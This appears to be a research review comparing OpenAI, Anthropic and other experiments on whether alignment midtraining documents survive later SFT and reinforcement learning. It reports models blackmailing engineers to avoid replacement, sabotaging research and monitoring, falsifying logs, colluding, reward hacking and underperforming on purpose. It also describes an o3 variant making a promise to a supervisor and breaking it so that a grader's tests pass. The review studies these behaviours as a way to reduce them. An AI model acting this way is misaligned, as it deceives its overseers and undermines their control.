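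OpenAI's seven chat tests were less similar to the documents. Some measured compliance with the company's published rules for model behaviour, deception in real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to provoke it, and judgement in dilemmas from fields such as health and law. Others gave the model a chance to blackmail someone or remove a safety check. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well on five of the seven tests. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on the dilemmas.

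Both document models also did at least as well as the model with no documents on every chat test, and substantially better on blackmail and the dilemmas. The researchers say they have no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes led to better results than aligned ones. They suggest that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it needs fewer RL examples to learn good behaviour. Testing this would require a control with an equal amount of text on another subject.

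Behaviour improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, although no reward depended on it. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the amount of RL matters more than the documents when a test differs enough from them. Part of the improvement could come from models learning to recognise tests and work out which answers the testers want. The researchers did not control for this evaluation awareness and say future work should measure it.

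Some of the agent tests came from an Apollo Research set designed to detect covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. In the others, the model had to solve coding problems with no honest solution, so any pass proved that it had cheated. Averaged over all these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents did best on the tests for collusion between agents and for falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking a long document. With one training run per arm and this many tests, chance alone could put a model first on a few tests and last on others.

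A finding of no difference in agent tasks could mean that the documents never affected behaviour there or that RL removed their effect. OpenAI mostly describes its result as a failure to generalise, and the multiple-choice results support that description because the difference on those questions survived the same RL. The company's summary also makes the stronger claim that the harm from misaligned documents tends to disappear with reasoning training, which fits the chat and agent results better than the multiple-choice ones.

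### Tice's reply

Cameron Tice, the first author of the original study, accepted most of these findings but was more optimistic. He pointed out that the differences on the multiple-choice questions and in several chat tests had lasted through heavy RL without reducing capability, and that the documents seemed to help in some of the agent tests whose subjects they covered more directly. But he agreed that there was no broad improvement on the scheming tests, and took this as evidence that it is harder for descriptions of good behaviour to produce good behaviour in agents.

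Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which models each side compares. OpenAI emphasises the comparison between models trained on aligned and misaligned documents, which performed about equally even in chat. Tice emphasises the comparison between models trained with and without the documents, in which those trained with them did better, especially early in RL. The chat results do show some persistence if the term means a lasting difference from a model without the intervention. But misaligned documents provided about the same benefit, so that benefit can't be the disposition that the aligned documents describe. Tice similarly concludes that most of the effect comes from making alignment concepts more salient, not from giving the model a well-behaved character.

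He adds that this happened without any preference training. The misaligned documents seemed to help OpenAI's models even though the models had no safety training. This is a problem for Tice and colleagues' idea that such documents help because later safety training can suppress the behaviour the documents describe.

Tice also says his team produced the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, and he is confident that better documents would have a larger effect on agents. Anthropic's experiment comes closest to testing that prediction.

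### Anthropic's constitution documents

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from a failure in Anthropic's models. In fictional scenarios where an AI agent learns that its company plans to replace it, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed the engineer responsible. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that the rate reached 96% in one version of the scenario. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or had failed to discourage a tendency from pretraining.

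The researchers came to favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, so it gave the model little guidance about how to act as an agent. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a research project much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

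If the tendency comes from documents the model was trained on, training it on more documents might change it. The researchers had Claude write documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, then split them into several thousand subtypes and drafted several documents for each subtype. New instances of Claude rewrote the drafts and scored them for consistency with the constitution, and the researchers filtered the documents by score. They also generated stories about AIs that act according to the constitution. Many of the stories describe the AI's reasoning and emotional state, but they are not specifically about blackmail.

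The researchers trained base models on these texts, then did a small amount of general SFT. Anthropic calls the method synthetic document fine-tuning, but the models trained on the documents before post-training, as in midtraining, rather than after it. Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly lowered the rate of misaligned actions. A corpus of more than 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a version with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens.

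The best-known result from this work, a fall from 65% to 19% (46 percentage points, or 2.07 in log-odds), was measured after document training and SFT but before RL. It therefore gives the size of an effect that RL might change, but isn't evidence that the effect persists through RL.

Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less, which is some evidence that they learned more than the wording of the constitution. This evidence is limited because larger corpora improved both measures, and the smaller corpora contained somewhat different mixtures of documents. The models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues found the same discrepancy in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn a character thoroughly without fully adopting it.

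### Following the difference through RL

To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model from Anthropic's small Haiku class. The first had only general SFT, mostly on mathematics, coding and other harmless tasks. The second was trained on the constitution documents before the same SFT. The other two were also trained on the documents, but their SFT used carefully written examples of either harmless behaviour or answers to questions about the model's values.

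The researchers then ran RL on all four versions, using a subset of Anthropic's training environments that targets harmlessness. During the run, they tracked the models' behaviour with the blackmail scenario and related ones, questions about the constitution, and an automated assessment that covers a wider range of behaviour. Anthropic reports that the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing actively admirable behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the documents interact positively with RL.

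Suppose, for illustration, that RL lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 55% in the version without documents and from 19% to 10% in a version with them. The gap between the two would barely change in percentage points, from 46 to 45, but it would grow from 2.07 to 2.40 in log-odds. If both rates fall from these starting points and the gap in percentage points stays the same, RL has lowered the odds of blackmail by a larger factor in the model with documents.

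Only the two versions with the same general SFT isolate the effect of the documents. The other two might have done better because of their SFT, and no version had the better SFT without the documents. Such SFT examples can have a large effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Its average rate of misaligned actions in three scenarios fell from 22% to about 1%.

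The choice of RL tasks also limits what we can conclude from the experiment. The researchers chose harmlessness tasks because they expected them to reduce misaligned behaviour the most. This makes the experiment a good test of whether the documents are redundant, since the version without them might have caught up with safety training, though it apparently did not. A scaled-down version of Anthropic's alignment training reduced misaligned actions only slightly in a Haiku-class model, and the improvement levelled off early. So there is a good case that the documents add something this safety training does not provide by itself.

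RL for harmlessness is a much weaker test of erosion, because it pushes a model in the same direction as the documents did. One reader objected that Anthropic had left out the RL most likely to cause problems. In these scenarios, an AI often resorts to blackmail to pursue a goal it has been given, so training that rewards completing tasks might bring the behaviour back. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it.

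Results from released models do little to settle this. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios very similar to the test. For later models, Anthropic changed its SFT data and RL environments as well as adding documents. Their scores show that the combined changes work on this evaluation, but not how much the documents contributed.

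### The two experiments compared

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Size of o4-mini | Haiku class |
| Documents | Fictional AIs that choose an aligned or a misaligned action | Texts about Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that act by it |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens per arm | Over 300 million tokens in the full corpus |
| Insertion point | After pretraining, before SFT | After pretraining, before SFT |
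| Comparison model | No documents and no replacement text | No documents and no replacement text |
| RL tasks | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions | Harmlessness |
| Safety training | None | A little in the general SFT, and the focus of RL |
| Tests | Multiple choice, chat (including blackmail), scheming, impossible coding tasks | Blackmail and similar scenarios, questions about the constitution, automated assessment |
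| Outcome | Expected order on multiple choice, few consistent differences in chat, none on average for agents | More aligned versions kept their lead on all three kinds of test |

The two experiments had about the same insertion point and number of tokens, so neither factor is likely to explain their different conclusions. Both lack replacement text, which is a weakness.

The results also conflict less than the conclusions. In OpenAI's lightly adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model trained on aligned documents blackmailed less than the one trained on misaligned documents, and both did substantially better than the model trained on neither. The 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models that Cho and colleagues midtrained on constitutional documents also blackmailed less than their control after SFT. These two experiments and Anthropic's used different models and different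 later training, but the effect on blackmail was in the same direction in all three. OpenAI's negative conclusion rests mainly on tests that Anthropic's researchers did not use, such as the impossible coding tasks.

Different tests probably don't fully explain the companies' different results, because the lead in Anthropic's experiment extended to an automated assessment of many kinds of behaviour. The documents may matter too. Anthropic's were rewritten and filtered several times, and many describe Claude by name, so the model could connect them with the character it would later play. OpenAI's are about AIs with invented names, such as Astra, and a model might learn how Astra behaves without concluding anything about itself. The effect of the name in the sabotage scenario makes this plausible. However, Anthropic's first set of stories, which was meant to change expectations about AI in general,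 also worked.

Anthropic's researchers emphasise that it helps to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. That can't be the whole difference either, since OpenAI's aligned documents also explain why the AI avoids the alternative. But those documents lack a single set of principles that connects one situation to another. A model trained on the constitution might apply it to a coding task that no document mentions, though Anthropic's published results don't include a test of this.

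### The direction of the RL

The RL tasks seem to me the most important difference, and other experiments give some idea of how much they can matter.

The two companies tested RL that was neutral towards the documents and RL that supported them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested RL that opposed them. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, using documents, SFT and RL, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The documents came after the model's original post-training, so this does not test a pretraining intervention, but it does show how opposing rewards can affect a disposition a model has already learned.

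In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The share of these requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps. The models with constitution training had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up by 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. The rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

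Some effects of the constitution training survived RL. After RL on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks unlike those in training. After RL on harmful requests, they lied only slightly more than before, while gpt-oss-20b's lying increased more. Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that RL that opposes a disposition mainly overrides it in the behaviour being rewarded, and that tests of other behaviours can still show persistence.

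Baines and colleagues reversed the midtrained model's preference for the shipping charter by replacing only 2% of their fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter. A few environments with flawed scoring might have a similar effect in a commercial RL mix, but neither company's experiment deliberately included any.

The outcome may also depend on training settings unrelated to the direction of the RL. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained Nemotron models on documents that confine unsafe behaviour to a context marked by an invented token. The documents reduced misaligned behaviour outside that context after both SFT and RL in a 120-billion-parameter model, but the result did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested persistence at only one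 model size, so either could have used an unusually good or bad configuration.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct comparison would pair each set of documents with each type of RL. Researchers would train three versions of one base model, one on OpenAI's aligned documents, one on constitution documents and one on an equal amount of unrelated text. After the same SFT, one copy of each version would get RL on mathematics and coding, and another would get RL for harmlessness. Researchers would then run both companies' tests on all six models.

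Let R be the persistence ratio in log-odds, with the model trained on unrelated text as the control. If the RL tasks explain the companies' results, R should be higher after RL for harmlessness, whichever set of documents is used. If the documents explain them, R should be higher for the constitution documents after either kind of RL. If R is high only for constitution documents followed by RL for harmlessness, the two work together, as Kutasov and colleagues believe. If the choice of tests explains the results, both sets of documents should reduce blackmail and neither should reduce cheating on impossible coding tasks, whichever RL follows. The gap in cheating before RL would then be too small to calculate a useful ratio, so the researchers would need to report the gaps instead of R.

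This experiment would be affordable at small scale. Six runs of the post-training recipe for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model would take about 75,000 GPU hours and cost about $110,000 to $225,000. Repeating the experiment with three seeds would triple the cost. A model of this size might be too weak to carry out a blackmail plot or cheat cleverly, in which case the researchers would need a larger one.

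The companies could partly answer the question with models they have already trained. Anthropic could give its two versions with the same general SFT, one trained on the documents and one not, RL on mathematics, coding and agent tasks with no reward for harmlessness. If the gap in blackmail rates closed, the persistence Anthropic reported would depend on RL that rewards harmlessness. OpenAI could give its three models safety training after their reasoning RL and repeat the agent tests. If a gap appeared only then, it would suggest that the documents had changed how the models respond to safety training.

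## Testing whether early data changes what later training teaches

A persistence ratio is based on the idea that early data creates a disposition, which later training then acts on. Early data might also change what a model learns from the later training. To test this, researchers can train models on different early data, then train them all on the same later examples, chosen to fit more than one lesson, and see which lesson each model learns. They can also hold the early data fixed and vary the later training, for instance by adding a few examples that contradict the early documents.

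### Two lessons from the same examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect with preferences about cheese. They wrote two model specs, which are statements of how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then gave both copies identical SFT on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the model trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

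They then tried a spec more relevant to safety, which explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The SFT consisted of short conversations without tools, but in the test the model was a company's email agent. It learned that it might be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data.

| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
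|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec-based SFT | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same SFT | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference in Qwen2.5 and a smaller one in Qwen3, where SFT had already removed most of the misaligned actions. Li and colleagues also varied the SFT from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The documents helped at every amount, and models trained on them matched SFT alone with 10 to 60 times fewer examples. But the difference shrank as SFT increased, and at the largest amounts of SFT with written reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no misaligned actions with or without the documents. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit might not last through heavy reasoning training, though the test can't show whether a difference remains when both models' rates of misaligned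 actions are near zero.

The blogger 152334h objects that most of the study's experiments did not midtrain a base model. A later reproduction supports this for at least one of the agent experiments, since it started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model. That experiment therefore resembles synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on a finished model, followed by more supervised finetuning (SFT). It can show that the documents affect the next stage of training, but not that they would have affected the model's original post-training if they had come before it.

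### Separating a changed lesson from a lasting effect

Documents about American values might simply make a model more pro-American, whatever training follows. Baines and colleagues, who carried out the reproduction, point out that the cheese experiment needs to rule this out. For a trait with rate T, they calculate an interaction, which can be written as

I = [T(documents, SFT) − T(documents, no SFT)] − [T(no documents, SFT) − T(no documents, no SFT)]

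Each bracket is the change the cheese SFT produces. If the documents have the same effect with or without the cheese examples, the brackets are equal and I is zero. A positive I means the same examples raised the trait more, or lowered it less, in the model already trained on the documents.

Baines and colleagues measured the interaction I for both specs in six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The results were also largely inconsistent between specs. Llama had an interaction of 0.16 for American values and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had 0.20 for affordability and almost none for American values. The reproduction makes the cheese result look much less general, although it was approximate, because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and it used one run per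 condition where Li and colleagues had used four.

A positive interaction does not show that the later training increased the trait. In OLMo, the interaction I was 0.09 for American values, but the cheese SFT made the model with the documents *less* pro-American. The interaction was positive only because the SFT lowered the trait even more in the model without the documents. The documents therefore limited the loss of pro-American values, but they did not lead the model to learn those values from the cheese data.

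### A task with two motives

For their main experiments, Baines and colleagues invented a shipping task called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages by following either a set of rules called the Charter or a profit motive called Coin. Under the Charter, a crew must have enough skill, fewer than three voyages that week and any required specialty. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules to break ties. Under Coin, the clerk picks the crew with the lowest total price. Because the Charter never mentions price, the researchers could make the two motives agree or conflict by changing only the crews' price quotes.

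They midtrained models on an equal mix of ordinary text and documents about clerks who follow one motive or the other. The control received only ordinary text. A planning model that had seen neither rule chose each document's title, audience and summary, and other models wrote each document twice, once for each motive. This pairing is a careful control because the two sets differ in little except the motive.

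The experiments covered models from the Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.5 families, with up to a billion tokens of documents, counting repetition. The largest set had 250 million tokens, and the model went through it four times. After midtraining, the models went through general instruction training and then SFT on 8,192 Dispatch examples. In the ambiguous version, both motives led to the same crew in every example, and the response usually contained only the assignment, without a reason.

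On new cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, usually followed its midtrained motive. The Charter version chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the Coin version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The control chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest crew 55% of the time.

Before this SFT, many answers were unreadable or named some other crew. Among those that followed one motive or the other, both the Charter model and the control favoured the Charter about 70% of the time. Training on the ambiguous examples then moved the control towards Coin and the Charter model further towards the Charter, even though the examples contained no information about which motive was right. A researcher who tested the models only before SFT might have concluded that the Charter documents had no effect on the balance between the motives.

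### A small dose of conflicting examples

The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflicted and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The Charter model's rate of Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%.

| Model and midtraining | Charter choices after ambiguous SFT | Charter choices with 2% Coin examples |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, control | 37% | 5% |
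| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens on the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion tokens on the Charter | 89% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B, control | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens on the Charter | 75% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, control | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens on the Charter | 65% | 9% |

Five times as many documents made GLM only slightly more resistant to conflicting data. Baines and colleagues conclude that a tiny fraction of such data can erase the effect of midtraining. A four-billion-parameter model showed no effect of midtraining even with purely ambiguous examples.

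The dose is less tiny than it sounds. Suppose the model were an ideal reasoner trying to work out which motive the examples reflect. Its odds in favour of the Charter after n conflicting examples would be

odds after = odds before × [P(choice if Charter) / P(choice if Coin)]ⁿ

An ambiguous example is equally likely under either motive, so it doesn't change the odds between them. If a Charter follower picks the cheapest crew by mistake 5% of the time and a profit-seeker picks it 95% of the time, each conflicting example divides the odds favoring the Charter by 19. Two such examples would reduce those odds from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 40. SFT isn't exact inference of this kind, but the calculation illustrates the effect of the 164 examples, which contained all the evidence about what to do when the motives conflict and consistently favored profit. Midtraining would have to be extraordinarily strong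 to withstand that evidence.

Whether the conflicting examples "erased" the effect also depends on the comparison, because they pushed the control towards Coin as well. In GLM, the gap between the Charter model and the control shrank from 53 percentage points to 8, which leaves 15% of the effect, or about 38% if measured in log-odds. In the two Gemma models, no gap clearly remained.

The reverse experiment gave a different result. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, the GLM model with Coin midtraining went from 92% Coin choices to 46%. The paper calls this a reversal of the preference too, but the model still chose Coin slightly more often than the Charter, which it followed 38% of the time. The control fell from 55% Coin choices to 9%. The gap between the two models was 37 points both before and after, so by this measure the effect of midtraining persisted in full. About a tenth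 of the answers from both contaminated models were unreadable, and each model had a single training run. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no such resistance, so the result may be specific to one run. It still shows why a persistence experiment needs to expose the control to the same conflicting examples.

Most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured each motive and the remaining 80% were ambiguous. A likely reason is that the roughly 800 examples favouring each motive trained the model directly towards an even split. One-sided evidence can't explain the result, because both motives had equal support.

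The safety-related experiment was more robust. Li and colleagues reported that their documents protected a model against SFT examples that violated the spec. Baines and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5 and found that with 2% violating examples, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model with the documents and from 44% to 65% in the model without them. With 20% violating examples, the model with the documents reached 67%, the same rate as the original model. They stress how quickly the protection weakened, which matters to a developer who wants a low rate. But with 2% violating examples, the documents still lowered the rate by 34 points, compared with 38 points when there were no violating examples.

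### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they would like midtraining to teach the rest. Baines and colleagues tested whether it can by leaving two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing crews out of the SFT examples but keeping them in the midtraining documents. This time, every SFT example followed the Charter, even where Coin would have chosen differently.

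All the models learned the five demonstrated rules, with or without Charter documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, midtraining raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Those gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents containing worked examples of the two rules with the same amount of general description. In another test, on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma with ambiguous SFT, midtraining raised Charter choices from 22% to 65% with the usual documents but only to 37% with documents that contained no worked examples.

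Part of what looks like learning from descriptions may therefore be learning from demonstrations in another format. To study descriptions alone, an experimenter has to filter out the demonstrations. Anthropic took this precaution in earlier work on reward hacking by using documents that discussed the behaviour but never demonstrated it.

Another experiment used "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. The SFT examples demonstrated four of its unusual rules and omitted four others. In GLM, use of the omitted rules fell from 75% before SFT to 50% after 1,024 examples, and in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model it fell from 48% to 9%, even though no example contradicted those rules. The models may have learned that the language consisted of only the four demonstrated rules and reverted to ordinary Python for everything else. If so,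 SFT that demonstrates only some of a set of principles could weaken the rest, and a test on the demonstrated principles would miss this.

### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

To compare RL with SFT, Baines and colleagues used a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters and grafted the changes from midtraining onto the public post-trained version instead of midtraining that version directly. They report that the Charter graft followed the Charter at a rate 34 points higher than the control after ambiguous SFT, but only 8 points higher after RL without written reasoning. Both RL models favoured Coin by a small majority.

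The contrast may be smaller than this, because the paper's full list of results gives Charter rates of 40% and 20% for the SFT models. The Charter graft also trained on more data than its control (190 million tokens versus 50 million). The grafts were added to a finished model, so the motive never went through the original post-training.

Geodesic's toy model suggests one reason RL might have brought the two models together. When two strategies earn the same reward, RL tends to amplify the more common one. Before the task training, the Charter graft already made more Coin choices (32%) than Charter choices (26%), so amplification would have pushed it in the same direction as the control. RL also favours whichever rule a model applies more accurately, which may not be the Charter when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. A graft that started with a clear majority of Charter choices would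 be a better test.

RL with written reasoning gave a less discouraging result. The Charter graft followed the Charter moderately more often than the control before RL, and its lead shrank only slightly over 256 steps. The runs without reasoning lasted 768 steps, so these results don't establish that reasoning protects the motive.

### Trying to change the meaning of reward hacking

Models that learn to hack their rewards on coding tasks can become misaligned in unrelated situations. One explanation is that the model already associates cheating with being a bad AI, so rewarding the cheating also strengthens the rest of that character. Inoculation prompting tries to break this connection. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe how developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. If the model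 was only doing what the prompt asked, rewarding the behaviour should change its character less.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these and an equal amount of ordinary text, then trained it with RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran.

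Before RL, the documents appeared to have worked. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model defended the new view of reward hacking in debate, applied it to related questions, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. But after the model learned to cheat during RL, it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to cheat without the documents. The misalignment score, an average of ten measures on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. Models trained with an inoculation prompt instead of documents scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

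Some of the difference existed before RL. Training on the documents alone made the model more willing to sabotage a planned system for monitoring it, though not worse on the other measures. Excluding the sabotage test did not change the conclusion. The model trained on the documents also learned to cheat sooner. But by the end, nearly all cheating runs in both groups were cheating almost 100% of the time, and misalignment stopped rising once they reached that rate.

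A second set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. The original model did not seem to make this connection. After the same RL, the model trained on these documents appealed to consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor RL alone produced a comparable increase, so the early data clearly changed what later training taught.

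Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one. This is plausible, but the two cases differ in other ways. One set of documents was meant to make a trait spread and the other to stop one from spreading, and misalignment is a much broader target than a style of moral reasoning. A stronger test would install an association with a known number of documents, try to remove it with different amounts of contrary material, and then run the same RL. That would vary the strength of the old association while keeping its subject fixed.

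They acknowledge that they used one model and one RL environment, and that a larger or more specific set of documents might work. Inoculation prompting doesn't always work either. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who built an earlier open version of the experiment, found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

### Confining a lesson to one context

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with documents that introduced something new, the invented token that marks a mode for unsafe behaviour. They midtrained the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of these documents and then gave it general SFT. Next, they trained it to give dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice with the invented token in the system prompt, and tested it without the invented token.

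The most informative comparison is with a model that had no special midtraining but received the same prompts, with the marker written in ordinary tokens. That model gave risky advice in 49% of test answers, compared with 21% for the midtrained model, and averaged 41% on broader misalignment tests, compared with 17%. Because the advice training was nearly identical, the difference must come mostly from what the midtrained model had learned about the token from the documents.

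In some versions, the dangerous advice was also written in German, in capitals or in verse. The midtrained model carried these styles over to other prompts but carried over less of the misalignment, so it had not ignored everything it learned in the marked mode.

Much of the reduction in broad misalignment apparently came from having a marked context at all. The researchers made control documents in which the token marked something harmless, such as a mode in which the AI relates every question to baking. These documents lowered broad misalignment by about 13 points on average, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Content mattered more for risky advice itself, which fell by about 9 points with the control documents and 32 with the documents about unsafe behaviour.

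The content of the documents also mattered more in RL. Without any intervention, rewarding a model for dangerous advice raised misalignment almost to the maximum. With documents covering a mixture of unsafe behaviours, misalignment stayed near zero outside the marked mode in every run. Documents on a single kind of unsafe behaviour only slowed the spread, and those on harmless subjects often failed to stop it. Inoculation prompting did well on average but failed in at least one run. But it did better than the documents when RL rewarded both dangerous advice and following formatting instructions. The midtrained models had partly associated the bad behaviour with formatting instructions, and it reappeared when a test question included them.

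A similar leak appeared after SFT. Telling the midtrained model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the special token, raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. Adding more documents improved results up to 300 million tokens but then worsened them, with risky advice reaching 38% at 1.8 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with so many examples of misbehaving AIs, the misbehaviour may become more prominent to the model than the condition attached to it.

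These results fit the distinction between new and existing associations, since a new token has no previous meaning to override. But the token also served as a cue during later training, whereas Jose and Stastny wanted documents that would work without one. O'Brien and colleagues also updated all of a base model's weights, while Jose and Stastny trained a LoRA adapter on a finished model. Training the same base model on each set of documents, with and without a cue during RL, would show which difference matters.

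### Resemblance to real post-training

An invented task gives the experimenter control. No model has read about the Dispatch Charter before, and Baines and colleagues could adjust prices until the control model chose between the motives fairly evenly. By contrast, pretraining gives a model many associations with real values such as honesty or profit. If new associations are easier to install than old ones are to change, Dispatch should be a favourable case for midtraining, which makes the fragility of midtraining's effect there more worrying. On the other hand, years of human writing in favour of honesty might reinforce documents about an honest AI, while the Charter has no such support.

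The 2% dose is realistic in one respect. Commercial RL uses many environments, and in one with a scoring flaw the evidence can be as one-sided as in Dispatch, since every undetected cheat earns a reward. But the conflicting examples in Dispatch came from the same task later used to test the model. In conversation, the contaminated model still endorsed the Charter almost as often as the uncontaminated one. Those endorsements might be insincere, or the examples might have changed the model's motive only for assigning crews. The second explanation is plausible because Khursheed and colleagues found that RL opposing a disposition mainly overrides it in the behaviour being rewarded. Researchers could check by writing a second task governed by the same Charter, putting the conflicting examples in one task and testing the model's choices in the other.

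Baines and colleagues think that real pipelines contain small amounts of conflicting data and behaviours that no example demonstrates. They also list reasons for caution: most conditions had one training run, Dispatch is simple, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones the study copied. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their general SFT had 200,000 examples, against seven million reasoning examples in Nemotron's own post-training. They also acknowledge assuming that a developer knows which stage contains the harmful data and can put the token there. A developer who knew this might prefer to remove the data.

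## Measuring a disposition after reinforcement learning

The Dispatch models that still endorsed the Charter in conversation while assigning the cheapest crew would have passed a persistence test based on conversation and failed one based on crew assignments. Early documents can affect a model in several ways, and RL may remove only some of these effects. A persistence ratio describes only the effect that the researchers chose to measure.

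### What can survive

| What survives | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the documents | Factual questions about their content | Whether the knowledge affects any choice |
| Stated values | Open questions about what the model values and why | Whether it acts on those values |
| Choices in a familiar format | Multiple-choice dilemmas like those in its training | Whether it would carry out the action it picks |
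| Behaviour in agent tasks | A long task with tools, where misbehaving would help, scored from the log of actions | Whether it behaved well because it recognised a test |
| A tendency that returns | The same further training for every arm, followed by the other tests | Whether the tendency came back or the new training taught it |

In a transcript from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model identifies the honest course but does what it expects a grader to reward. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had trained a version of OpenAI's o3 on documents in which the company's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task succeeds, while the automated grader rewards finishing the task. They then asked the model to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool that it needed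 for the job. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the leadership's rule and concluded that the honest course was to report that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that a grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the job was unfinished, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

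Even tests of behaviour agree only weakly with each other. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. This is higher than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on another. An experiment that measures persistence with a single test therefore gives little evidence about persistence on other tests.

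### Distance from the documents

Researchers can order their tests by similarity to the intervention documents. The most similar tests reword situations from the documents. Others apply the same principles to new situations, then to subjects that no document mentions, and finally to long tasks with tools. It helps to change one thing at a time. In OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining, the differences between models shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents, but the agent tasks differed from the documents in both subject and format, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

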